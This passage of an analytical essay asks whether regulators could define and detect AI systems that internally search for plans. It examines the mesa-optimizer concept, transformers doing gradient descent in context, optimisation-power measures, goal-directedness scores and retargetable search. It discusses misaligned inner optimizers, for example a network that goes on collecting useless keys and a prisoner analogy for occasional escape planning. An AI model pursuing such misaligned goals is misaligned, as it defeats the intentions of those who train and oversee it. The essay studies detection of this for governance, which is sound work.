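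The same problem arises with a chess policy network, which scores every legal move, and a language model, which scores every possible next token. Transformers also contain attention layers, which gather information from other positions in the text. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a blog post from a training programme for alignment researchers, says these layers might technically qualify because they scan many inputs and reweight them. The post calls this an unhelpful way to think about transformers, but a company facing a ban couldn't rely on a court to agree.

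Requiring a minimum number of candidates would make things worse, because it would exclude the van program, which has four, before the classifier, which has 1,000. In a reply in the "too narrow" discussion, the original poster estimates that people usually weigh at most three or four alternatives when making a decision. Requiring several rounds, with later candidates depending on earlier scores, would exclude the classifier, but also the van program, which can score its four routes independently.

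The most promising extra condition is that the score must come from working out what would follow if the system chose the candidate. The van program does this when it adds up the minutes along a route. The classifier doesn't predict what will happen after it answers "cat". The condition excludes the spelling corrector, which searches without considering future actions, so the rule becomes a test for planning. That may be acceptable, since planning is what Cohen and colleagues want to restrict. A larger problem is that the condition is hard to check. If a chess network gives a knight move a score of 0.6, that number could come from the look of the position or from working through the opponent's replies, and the examiner still has to answer the original question of which it was.

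### One gradient step inside an attention layer

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that transformers do this by running a small learning algorithm during the forward pass. This proposed algorithm is the best-studied candidate for a learned optimizer, and it is much simpler than a planning agent.

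Their basic case is fitting a straight line. The prompt contains N pairs of numbers, x and y, followed by a new x whose y the network has to predict. The line is y = Wx, and the squared error measures how badly a given W fits the examples:

L(W) = (1/2N) × Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) × Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), start from W = 0, and let η be 0.2. The errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each by its x gives −2 and −8, which add up to −10, so ΔW = −(0.2/2) × (−10) = 1. The new line is y = x, and it predicts 3 for the query x = 3. The right answer is 6. The step has cut the squared error from 5 to 1.25, and a second step would raise W to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

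An attention layer can get the same prediction without ever writing down W. It compares the query with each example by multiplying their x values, multiplies the result by the example's y, and adds everything up:

(0.2/2) × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × 30 = 3

von Oswald and colleagues proved that suitable weights make the two calculations identical for a linear attention layer, which omits the softmax function that standard layers use to turn comparisons into proportions. They then trained such a layer on random regression problems, and it arrived at essentially the weights they had constructed by hand. It made the same errors as one gradient step, including on inputs of a different size from those in training. They concluded that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers.

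Later theory supports the result for this simple setting. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one gradient step is the best that a single linear attention layer can do on linear regression data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training finds this solution under a condition on the data. The resulting "mesa-optimizer" can still learn poorly, because recovering the true pattern in the data requires a stronger condition.

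It is less clear whether the layer meets the 2019 definition. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as search, but they don't say whether one step is enough. In the example, the layer never computes the errors 5 and 1.25, and neither W = 0 nor W = 1 has to appear among its activations. The same arithmetic can also be described without search, as each example contributing its y value in proportion to how well its x matches the query. The blog post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* points out that one gradient step on a linear model is also a single matrix multiplication, which a linear layer can naturally express.

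Networks with several layers come closer to a recognisable search. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers only to predict the next item in synthetic sequences. They wrote the proposed mesa-objective as a formula, the total squared error of a simple model that predicts each item from the one before. Their theory predicted that early layers would copy each item next to its successor, and linear probes found the previous item in the first layer's output. They also designed a "mesa-layer" that finds the least-squares solution in one step. They reserve "mesa-optimizer" for a mechanism acquired through training, so a rule that used the term would cover a network that learned this calculation but might not cover one that had it built in.

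The evidence is weaker for more realistic networks. The critical post notes that with softmax attention or additional nonlinear layers, the trained networks no longer match gradient descent exactly. With more linear layers, they match a variant of gradient descent with an extra tuned parameter, which makes agreement easier. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. When they showed the model eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its answers changed with the order, whereas gradient descent that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order. They also objected that the hand-built construction needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's are far less sparse. This second argument is weaker, because von Oswald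 and colleagues had noted that only the products of certain matrices need to match the construction, and matrices with few zeros can have a sparse product.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, returned to regression with a more standard transformer. Each input had 20 numbers, but the training inputs varied in only 10 of the 20 directions. The transformer failed on the other directions, which a true least-squares solver handles just as well, and even on familiar inputs its error was orders of magnitude higher than the solver's. This is good evidence against a general least-squares algorithm, though the network could still be running a cruder version that works only in the directions covered in training. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) treats it as unclear whether findings from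 simplified settings carry over to standard transformers, and the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes the idea that each layer performs one gradient step as "still-debated".

Even if the idea is right, a least-squares solver is an odd target for a safety rule. Its objective is to fit the examples in the prompt, as a spreadsheet does when it draws a trend line. It takes no actions and has no preferences about what happens next. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and methods generalise to the real world, but their definition doesn't require this. Several technical papers call the regression networks mesa-optimizers, so an expert witness could reasonably testify that a ban on mesa-optimizers covers them.

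### Heuristics that do the work of search

The definition can also miss systems that a rule based on it would be meant to cover. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares a neural network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time to work through a tree of replies and relies on heuristics shaped by years of careful search. The resulting move may be nearly as good as one found by searching.

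The post argues that transformers probably work in a similar way. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of steps in one forward pass. It also can't call the same routine repeatedly, so it would have to learn a separate copy in each layer that needed it. A mixture of heuristics and fragments of search would probably make better use of this limited capacity. If so, larger models would gradually use more heuristics and fragments of search, with no clear point at which a model becomes a mesa-optimizer. One testable prediction is that networks trained on small versions of the knapsack problem, in which a solver chooses the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, should learn heuristics rather than the standard exact algorithms. These arguments apply less to recurrent networks, which can reuse the same weights over several rounds.

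A network may also search for something other than a finished answer. *Searching for Search*, another blog post, gives the example of a chess player who looks for threats. Any good plan has to deal with a serious threat, so identifying one rules out most moves without considering them individually. An examiner who probed for candidate moves would find none, because the player's candidates are threats. Strong players also remember groups of pieces as single units, and a network that compressed positions similarly might hold its candidates in a form that no existing probe can read. A negative result shows only that the network doesn't represent candidates in the format the test was built to find.

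The "too narrow" discussion raises a more basic objection, that a network can competently pursue the wrong goal without searching. Its opening post describes a network that learns to head for the nearest key in a maze game because collecting keys is a good way to get reward. In a new setting where keys are useless, it might keep collecting them. It doesn't need search to do this, since following walls until a key is in sight and then moving towards it works fairly well. A ban on mesa-optimizers wouldn't cover this network, even though it could fail in the way that motivated the 2019 paper.

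### Whether search is a well-defined category

Some critics think no better wording will solve these problems, because the procedures people call search have too little in common. Binary search finds a name in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, and it discards entries without scoring them. Gradient descent adjusts one candidate. An evolutionary program produces many candidates at random, keeps the best, and varies them. A definition that covers all of these has to be something like "starts with a range of options and narrows or revises them until one remains". *Searching for Search* observes that an image classifier also narrows things down, since each layer discards irrelevant detail until the network outputs one label.

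A definition based on one algorithm would give examiners something specific to look for but would miss other algorithms. Examiners could instead test for separate steps, such as scoring or modifying an option, which are easier to define. That would be useful for research, but as a legal test it would again include the classifier, which also scores options. Another proposed fix is to change only the network's goal and check whether it becomes competent at the new one.

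Hubinger replies that the definition was never meant to classify every network. He told Filan that many models have no coherent search process or objective, and that "mesa-optimizer" is for the ones that do. He accepted that some worrying models may fall outside it. This is a reasonable defence of a research concept, which can be useful if its central cases are clear, but it's less helpful to a regulator, who has to decide the unclear cases too.

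Defenders of the definition also answer the objection that people, the usual example of mesa-optimizers, act mostly on habit. In the "too narrow" discussion, one participant imagines three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day, Carol would leave only if she found an open door, and Bob spends an hour a day working on an escape plan but otherwise lives like Carol. For a prison architect, Bob is nearly as dangerous as Alice. On this view, the test is whether explicit search in pursuit of a misaligned goal explains any non-negligible part of a system's behaviour. That would settle how much search is enough, but examiners would have the difficult task of finding a process that may run only occasionally.

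A third reply in the same discussion concedes more. One of the 2019 paper's authors writes that its main claim was that a system's goals can differ from its training objective, and is happy to drop the claim that such systems are well described as optimizers. The key-collecting network then becomes a central case. But this removes the part of the definition that an examiner could hope to find in the activations, and leaves the definition dependent on an account of what a goal is. The original paper assumed that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, though it acknowledged in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

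Commenters on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cited the gradient-descent experiments as evidence that transformers do learn clean, general algorithms. One pointed to a probe that read the fitted line's weights from a network's activations, seemingly more accurately in later layers, as one would expect if the network were improving an estimate step by step. A reply defending the post called the evidence inconclusive, but said that finding a network that uses an exact algorithm for the knapsack problem would change the author's mind. Later results from Hill and colleagues favour the sceptics, at least for regression.

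### The three ordinary programs

The definition clearly excludes the thermostat and includes the hand-written chess program, but whether it includes the spam filter is disputed.

| Program | Candidates | Objective function | Optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None, unless "on" and "off" count | A set point, but nothing scores the options against it | No |
| Spam filter with two scores | "Spam" and "not spam" | Learned weights that score each label | Yes on a literal reading; no if scores must come from predicted consequences |
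| Hand-written chess program | Legal moves and the replies to them | Shannon's evaluation function, applied through minimax | Yes |

Filan offered Hubinger the thermostat as an example of a system that seems from outside to have an objective but doesn't represent one internally. Hubinger thought it was probably a good example, though an edge case because it is so simple. Whether the spam filter counts as an optimizer depends on how the programmer wrote it, since the version with one score and a cut-off has no candidates to compare.

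The chess program meets every part of the definition of an optimizer, and an inspector could confirm this by reading the code. It still isn't a mesa-optimizer, because a programmer wrote its search rather than training producing it. Of the three, only the spam filter was trained. A rule limited to mesa-optimizers would therefore exempt the chess program, which clearly searches, and leave inspectors to argue about whether the filter does.

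## Measures of optimization power

Measures of optimization power compare the outcome a system achieved with the outcomes that were possible. They require only the system's results, whereas applying the mesa-optimizer definition requires finding a search in the network's activations. They also produce a number, which is convenient for setting thresholds.

### Counting the better outcomes

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed the original measure. It starts from a preference ordering, which ranks every possible outcome from best to worst. The inspector counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and converts the share into bits:

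optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all possible outcomes)

An outcome scores 1 bit if half of the possible outcomes are at least as good, and each further halving of that share adds one bit. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits.

Suppose a van leaves the depot, makes ten deliveries and finishes at the last address. A shorter total time is better. There are 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders. If no two orders take the same time, the quickest scores log₂ 3,628,800, or about 21.8 bits. A rule of thumb, such as always driving to the nearest remaining address, might produce an order that only just falls within the best 1%, which scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The slowest order scores 0 because every order is at least as good.

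The score reflects rank and ignores the size of the improvement. If the quickest order takes 180 minutes and the one from the rule of thumb takes 183, the extra 15 bits save only three minutes. The online discussion *How to measure optimisation power* opens with the complaint that a solution can be vastly harder to find and only slightly better. One participant replies that this is a fact about the problem, which leaves little room for improvement, and that the measure should reflect that. This seems fair for a measure of difficulty, but a regulator may care more about the size of the improvement.

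### What someone has to fix first

People tend to give little credit for a solution they find obvious. *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's follow-up post from the same year, explains this as a change of baseline, from random outcomes to the ones a competent person would think of. Suppose the same two programs are scored against 100 routes that an experienced dispatcher would consider, including the quickest. The quickest route now scores only 6.6 bits, as much as the rule of thumb scored against all 3,628,800 routes. If half of the dispatcher's routes are at least as good as the rule of thumb's, the rule's score drops to 1 bit.

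Optimization power can be scored only after choosing an outcome space, a weighting over outcomes, a preference ordering and a default behaviour, meaning what would happen without the system. Changing any of these choices can greatly change the score for the same outcome.

| What changes | Example | Score of the quickest order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All orders count equally, ranked by total time | 21.8 bits |
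| Outcome space | Outcomes include 60 departure times, and the van leaves at the only one that gives the shortest trip | 27.7 bits |
| Weighting | Sensible-looking orders count for more, so the quickest has a weight of 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| Preference ordering | All that matters is delivering one urgent parcel first, which this order does | 3.3 bits |
| Default behaviour | Without the program, a dispatcher would find the quickest order half the time | 1.0 bit |

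The preference ordering is harder to establish for a trained network than for a delivery van. Yudkowsky suggests using some of the evidence to infer what a system prefers and the rest to test whether that preference predicts its behaviour. The economist Robin Hanson commented that, without strong assumptions about which preferences are likely, almost any behaviour can be explained as optimizing something. Yudkowsky replied that a preference is worth attributing only if it helps to predict what happens next. This works reasonably well for scientists, but in an enforcement case the developer could propose a rival preference ordering that also predicts the behaviour and gives a score below the threshold.

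Choosing a default, meaning what would happen without the system, causes similar trouble. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 blog post, weights outcomes by their probability under the default, so a score of 2 bits means a one-in-four chance of doing at least as well without the system. One commenter called working out the correct default distribution "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so if a measure ignores the surroundings, a system can score well just because its location is convenient. But a baseline that includes the surroundings already contains a judgement about which tasks are hard, which the measure was supposed to provide.

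Knowledge about a system can also lower its score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noted that a program could already play provably correct checkers, and concluded that checkers no longer required any optimization power. Others objected that having a solution doesn't mean no optimization produced it. The paradox can be avoided by always measuring how surprising the result would be without an optimizer, regardless of what the inspector knows. A law using this measure would have to define that no-optimizer baseline in its text. If the baseline were typical current software instead, a system's score would fall every year even if the system didn't change.

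### Versions for uncertain outcomes and for sizes

The original formula scores a single outcome, but a program's choice can often lead to any of several outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore averages the score over the outcomes that an action might produce. If traffic makes a chosen order the quickest on half of all days and puts it at the 1% boundary on the others, its expected power is (21.8 + 6.6) / 2 = 14.2 bits.

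Averaging bits can give a higher score to a program with worse average results. If three equally likely routes last 20, 30 and 60 minutes, they score 1.58, 0.58 and 0 bits. A program that always picks the 30-minute route averages 0.58 bits. One that tosses a coin between the other two averages 0.79 bits, although its trips average 40 minutes.

The post tries to account for how much outcomes differ by using a utility function, which gives each outcome a number instead of just a rank. Its formula measures utilities relative to the worst outcome, then computes the fraction of the default expected gain that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If utility is minutes saved relative to the slowest route, the three routes have utilities of 40, 30 and 0. The 20-minute route accounts for 40/70 of the gain and scores 0.8 bits. The 30-minute route scores 0 because it and the 20-minute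 route account for all of the gain. The coin-tossing program therefore still scores higher, with an average of 0.4 bits.

The post abandons this version for another reason, which is that its scores depend on the worst outcome on the list, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. Adding an imaginary route that takes 10,060 minutes raises the best route's score from 0.8 to 1.6 bits. A developer could therefore change its score by arguing over whether to list disasters that nobody expects.

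A formula that the post credits to John Wentworth gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference in their expected utility. This gets the coin-tossing program right, but the number of bits depends on the units. Saving ten minutes counts as 10 bits if the company records minutes and 600 bits if it records seconds.

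No further adjustment is likely to remove all of these faults at once. If a score is an average over uncertain outcomes and always ranks a gamble with higher expected utility above one with lower, then by a standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern it can only be expected utility with a different zero point and unit. Such a score would measure how good the results are rather than how small a target the system hit.

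### Goal-directedness as predictability

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal predicts what a system does. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares the system with a family of imaginary agents that pursue the goal at every level of competence. Each imaginary agent behaves as randomly as its level of success allows, so the comparison assumes nothing beyond the goal. The formula can be written as

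MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log P_β(action | situation) − log(1/k)]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, k is the number of actions available at each, and the average is over what the system actually does. For a single decision, the imaginary agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). It chooses uniformly at random when β is 0 and picks the best action more often as β rises. When there are several decisions, the calculation also accounts for later choices.

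The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting agent does too, with β = log 2 ≈ 0.69. With natural logarithms, this agent's predictions score 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50 on average, while a random guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69. In bits, these MEG values are 0.28 and 1.

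On the ten deliveries, MEG can equal Yudkowsky's measure. A program that picks one stop at a time chooses among ten addresses, then nine, then eight, and so on. If every choice is the only optimal one, MEG reaches its maximum, log₂ (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1), which is again 21.8 bits. A program that always made the worst choice could reach the same maximum, because a negative β would predict its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving MEG a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would distinguish the two programs.

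MEG also avoids some of the faults described earlier. Changing the units from minutes to seconds doesn't affect it, because β adjusts to compensate, and it is zero for any goal the system can't affect. In tests on agents crossing a small windy grid beside a cliff, MEG fell towards zero as the agents took more random moves. It also fell when the target area grew from one square to four, even though the agents still acted optimally, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it.

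A system's MEG score depends heavily on what the inspector chooses to measure. Any deterministic program is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the inspector allows a goal such as "do exactly this". MacDermott and colleagues therefore say there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. MEG can also be misleadingly low if the system pursues something the inspector didn't think to measure. The score depends on the test distribution too. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if different first moves take them to different places for the rest of the test. The calculation requires running many alternative policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large systems. When the goal is unknown and a neural network has to represent it, the algorithm gives only a lower bound on MEG.

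Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no objective measurement is possible. They point out that if there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. This is a weak objection, since MEG gives every such mouse a score of zero. Their argument about the level of detail in which a goal is described is harder to answer. A program that seeks the quickest route and one that seeks the quickest route without tolls will behave identically on a map that has no toll roads. They also describe two mice that react to each other's moves. The causal model behind MEG doesn't allow such loops, and the game-theoretic alternatives quickly become too large to compute. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits the model that someone chose for it. The parties to a contract could handle this by naming the model, but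 legislators writing a statute would need a reason to prefer one model to another.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

A system may do badly because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's results with what its own skills should allow:

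goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them with an unreliable ruler. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates one block's height, then simulate the tower that this accuracy should produce. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated tower is 18 cm, and the model's actual tower is 17 cm, the model scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

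Most of the eight models the researchers tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because the models took too few measurements. The researchers left out reasoning models, which frequently invented the environment's responses, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The formula has a more lasting drawback as a legal threshold because it is designed to exclude ability from the score. A weak system that fully uses its limited ability therefore scores 1, as would a working thermostat.

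Another successor, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), combines behavioural tests with probes. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move through grids one step at a time, and trained a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of each grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were right on the reconstructed one. Many errors may therefore come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal, and a score based only on results would not separate the two.

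Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests alone are not enough, but their internal evidence isn't conclusive either. Replacing activations in a single layer at the positions they had probed didn't change the model's moves, and they leave the causal link open. In another test, the model collected a useless key placed in the grid in 17% of runs. This is a mild version of the key-collecting failure that critics of the mesa-optimizer definition had imagined.

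The Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari propose in *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026), is aimed more directly at governance. It scores purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. These dimensions come from American case law and philosophical accounts of intent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, describes the resulting levels as governance thresholds. For purpose, level 0 means "no goal representation" and purely reactive behaviour, while a system at level 2 keeps its goals within a single context or over a short horizon. The test infers goal representation from behaviour, based on whether goals survive ambiguity and attempts to redirect the system. Chiappetta and Mahari leave further validation to future work.

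### Why a table and a searcher get the same score

Measures that use only results cannot distinguish a program that searches for an answer from one that looks it up. A program that compares all 3,628,800 orders of ten addresses and picks the quickest scores 21.8 bits, and so does a stored list that contains the quickest order. MEG also gives the two programs equal scores, because they make identical choices. A legal definition of internal search has to separate them, so it cannot rely on a threshold on these scores alone.

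Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* treats an improbably good result as strong evidence that an optimization process produced it, but does not try to identify the mechanism or where the process is. This inference is correct for the stored list, since somebody had to find the quickest order before storing it. It is also correct for the bottle cap and for every trained network, since a search produced each of them. A high score therefore gives little help in deciding whether the network itself searches.

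A low score can also be misleading. A commenter on the same post imagines a field in which every optimizer achieves at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against the presence of an optimizer, even though a random outcome would score that high only once in 1,024 tries.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how sophisticated a method is. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, commented on *Optimization* that a tiny target in an enormous space is trivial to find if the whole space slopes towards it. A participant in *How to measure optimisation power* compares subtraction with choosing true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. When the two problems are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, their solutions earn the same number of bits, even though a pocket calculator can do the subtraction and nobody knows an efficient general method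 for the other problem.

### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's partial answer in 2008 was to divide optimization power by the resources used. He called the result intelligence, or efficient optimization, and kept "optimization power" for the ability to shape the world. A commenter, Tim Tyler, pointed out that the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search if resource use is ignored.

Others have argued that the original measure already accounts for resources, because a system that runs out of time before it acts achieves nothing and scores nothing. This is correct for a particular machine with a particular deadline. But an algorithm's score still varies with the deadline, so a rule would have to specify one.

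Dividing bits by resources is a misleading test for search because it can score a system that doesn't search above one that does. The exhaustive program examines 3,628,800 orders to achieve 21.8 bits, while the stored list achieves the same with one lookup, making it millions of times more efficient. The blog post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that search inside a network generally makes poor use of computation and memory. If so, a high ratio of bits to resources would more often indicate a heuristic than a search.

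If a regulator instead treated a low ratio as a sign of search, a heuristic that wastes computation would count as search, and an efficient search might not. For example, an exact method that reuses partial routes can solve the ten-delivery problem in roughly 100,000 steps, far fewer than checking every order would take.

Another option is to count the work that went into making the list. Yudkowsky similarly suggests measuring the prior optimization needed to get the same result. This would include the work done by the program that created the list, but it would also include the training of every trained network, whether or not the network searches. There is also no neutral set of resources to count. *Economic definition of intelligence* observes that whether something counts as a resource depends on the goal, because using it has to mean giving up something else of value.

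### New addresses

Testing on unfamiliar inputs works better. If the inspector replaces the ten addresses at random, the stored order is no better than a random one, which averages 1.4 bits. The exhaustive program still scores 21.8. A third program generates four random orders, works out how long each takes, and picks the quickest. This is plainly search, yet it averages only 3.0 bits.

| Program | Does it search? | Stored addresses | New addresses |
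|---|---|---|---|
| Stored best order | No | 21.8 bits | 1.4 bits on average |
| Nearest-address rule, if it stays on the 1% boundary | No | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Quickest of four random orders | Yes | 3.0 bits on average | 3.0 bits on average |
| Quickest of all orders | Yes | 21.8 bits | 21.8 bits |

Testing on new addresses reveals which program uses a stored order, but the rule of thumb still scores higher than the program that compares four candidates, so any threshold low enough to include that program also includes the rule. A threshold of 10 bits would exclude both and keep the exhaustive program, but it would also include a network that had learned very good rules of thumb. If such a network reliably produced one of the 100 quickest orders, it would score at least 15.1 bits without comparing any routes.

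As with the closed-road maps, the new addresses have to differ from the training data, but a system that does search may still fail on very strange ones because its world model is poor there. A different test changes the goal instead of the addresses, and the concept of retargetable search is an attempt to make that test precise.

### The thermostat and the chess program

Suppose that without a thermostat a room's temperature would be equally likely to fall in any of 20 one-degree bands. A thermostat that keeps it in the preferred band scores log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, for a single reading. Adding the scores for 24 hourly readings as though they were independent gives 104 bits for a day. But temperatures in neighbouring hours are closely related, and a ranking alone gives no reason to add the scores. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* notes that someone with only a ranking can at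 most pick out one point in the spread of results, such as the median, and must also choose freely which point to use.

In a chess position with 30 legal moves, choosing the best one scores log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If moves are ranked by a minimax program's own calculations, the program gets the maximum score by definition, provided there are no ties. If they are ranked by whether they keep a winning position, and ten of the 30 do, each of those ten scores only 1.6 bits. The baseline matters just as much over a whole game. If random moves would beat a certain opponent once in a million games, a win scores about 20 bits. If the baseline is a player who beats that opponent half the time, a win scores 1 bit. A chess policy network that played the same moves without search would get the same scores.

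MEG's ranking of the two programs is even less useful. A thermostat that makes one correct on-or-off decision a minute can score up to 1,440 bits a day, while a chess program with 30 options per move can score about 196 bits in a 40-move game. Dividing each total by its maximum would stop long tests from inflating the score, but then both programs could score 100%.

A threshold in bits would pick out systems that reliably achieve results that are rare under the chosen baseline, and it might be reasonable to regulate those systems. Yudkowsky argues that the power of an optimization process is what matters for large-scale harm, whether or not anyone would call the process intelligent. On this view, a law should restrict powerful systems regardless of their methods, and bits could measure capability alongside training compute.

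The measure works best in domains like delivery routes and board games, where inspectors can list the outcomes and agree on a ranking. Yudkowsky writes that exact measurement isn't possible outside small, formal domains. Cohen and colleagues want to restrict agents that act in the open world over long periods, for which nobody can yet supply the list of outcomes, the ranking or the default that the formula requires.

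## Retargetable search

An inspector can also change the system's goal instead of the map. The program that compares van routes takes the destination as an input, so it can find a route to the Market as easily as one to the Hospital. The stored table can't do this, because all of its lines lead to the Hospital. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), John Wentworth uses this difference to define general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. He calls such a process retargetable because changing the goal redirects the whole process.

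The definition doesn't specify how the process works. Wentworth wrote it partly because many people pictured search as listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store rarely does that. They may start with the tightest constraint, such as a free hour in the calendar, and then pick a shop near wherever they will be. Even standard algorithms for finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle solve many smaller problems, such as how to reach Sacramento, instead of comparing complete routes. A test for retargetability therefore has the drawback of not examining the mechanism, but it could detect a search that never lists finished candidates, which an examiner applying the mesa-optimizer definition might miss.

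### Why training might produce such a process

Wentworth argues that training favours compact methods. If a method needs few weights, the remaining weights can take many values without spoiling the result, so training has more ways of finding it. A network that faces varied problems can stay compact by reusing general parts. For example, a table of directions between 100 places needs almost 10,000 entries, while a route finder needs one map and one routine. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019. Wentworth adds that search problems contain smaller search problems. A routine that accepts any start and destination can plan each leg of a long journey by calling itself with a new destination, which a routine with a fixed destination can't do.

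An efficient search also needs heuristics, and a heuristic suited to one goal may be useless for another. Wentworth replies that a system can often generate heuristics by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, for example, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a reasonable guide to which corridors to try first. This heuristic works for any destination in the maze. He expects most heuristics to depend much more on the environment than on the goal.

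Wentworth's interest in retargetable search comes from a safety proposal. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) suggests finding a network's internal search and its concept of a suitable target, such as what the user intends, then pointing the search at that target. One commenter on the post thinks the systems that matter probably won't contain a retargetable search. A network can't examine 10^100 plans in one run, so it might compare ten, and most of the skill would be in the part that proposes them. If the goal changed, that part would still propose plans suited to the old goal. Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess engine. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible, its heuristics for recognising winning positions and its table of solved endgames would no longer help.

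Some heuristics depend heavily on the goal, as in the Stockfish example, while others, such as straight-line distance, do not. These examples don't show which kind large networks mostly learn. In the same discussion, Wentworth accepts that people, his main example of general-purpose searchers, spend most of their time acting on stored solutions. He also suggests that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. If that were true, retargetability would be an attractive legal boundary, but he offers it only as a possibility. The imagined network that keeps collecting useless keys is a small counterexample, because it competently does the wrong thing and has no search to redirect.

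### Three ways to change a goal

A user changes a language model's goal by writing a different prompt. The goal is ordinary text, mixed in with the rest of the model's input.

Designers can also build in a separate input for the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning. At every step, the agent receives the current state and a goal. The goal stays fixed for the whole attempt, and each goal has its own reward function. A policy is the function that turns the agent's state into an action, and researchers call it goal-conditioned when it also takes a goal as input.

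A third option is to edit the activations that represent the goal. This requires access to the network's internals and knowledge of where the goal is represented, whereas using a prompt or a goal input requires only the ability to run the system. A successful edit provides causal evidence about how the network works, while success with a new prompt shows only that the system can do what the prompt asks.

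### Counting the goals a system achieves

To turn the idea into a measurement, an inspector states a class of goals and a standard of success, changes only the goal, and counts:

retargetability = goals achieved to the stated standard / all goals in the class

The weights, the environment and the time limit have to stay the same when the goal changes. Otherwise a low score might be due to an unfamiliar environment rather than an unfamiliar goal.

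Suppose a robot works in a warehouse with 100 bays separated by shelves, and each bay is a possible goal. The robot achieves a goal if it reaches the bay from at least nine out of ten random starting points, on a route no more than 10% longer than the shortest. The inspector tests three controllers. The first is a planner that has a map and compares routes. The second is a table that stores directions to 20 of the bays. The third is a goal-conditioned policy, a neural network that takes the goal bay's position as input and was trained on the same 20 bays.

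| Controller | The 20 training goals | The other 80 goals | Retargetability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 20 | 80 | 100% |
| Stored table | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Goal-conditioned policy | 20 | 72 | 92% |

A threshold of 50% excludes the table and includes the other two. This is better than a threshold in bits, which can't distinguish a stored answer from a search until the inspector changes the problem. But the developers could raise the table's score to 100% by storing directions to the other 80 bays. The inspector therefore has to use goals that the developers couldn't have prepared for, which requires a class of many more than 100 goals.

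The obstacles matter as much as the goals. If the warehouse had no shelves, a controller could score 100% without comparing anything, by driving along the row until it was level with the target bay and then turning towards it.

### High scores without evident search

The policy's 92% is hard to interpret because two different mechanisms could produce it. The network might compare routes internally, or it might have learned roughly how far apart any two places are and always take the step that most reduces the distance.

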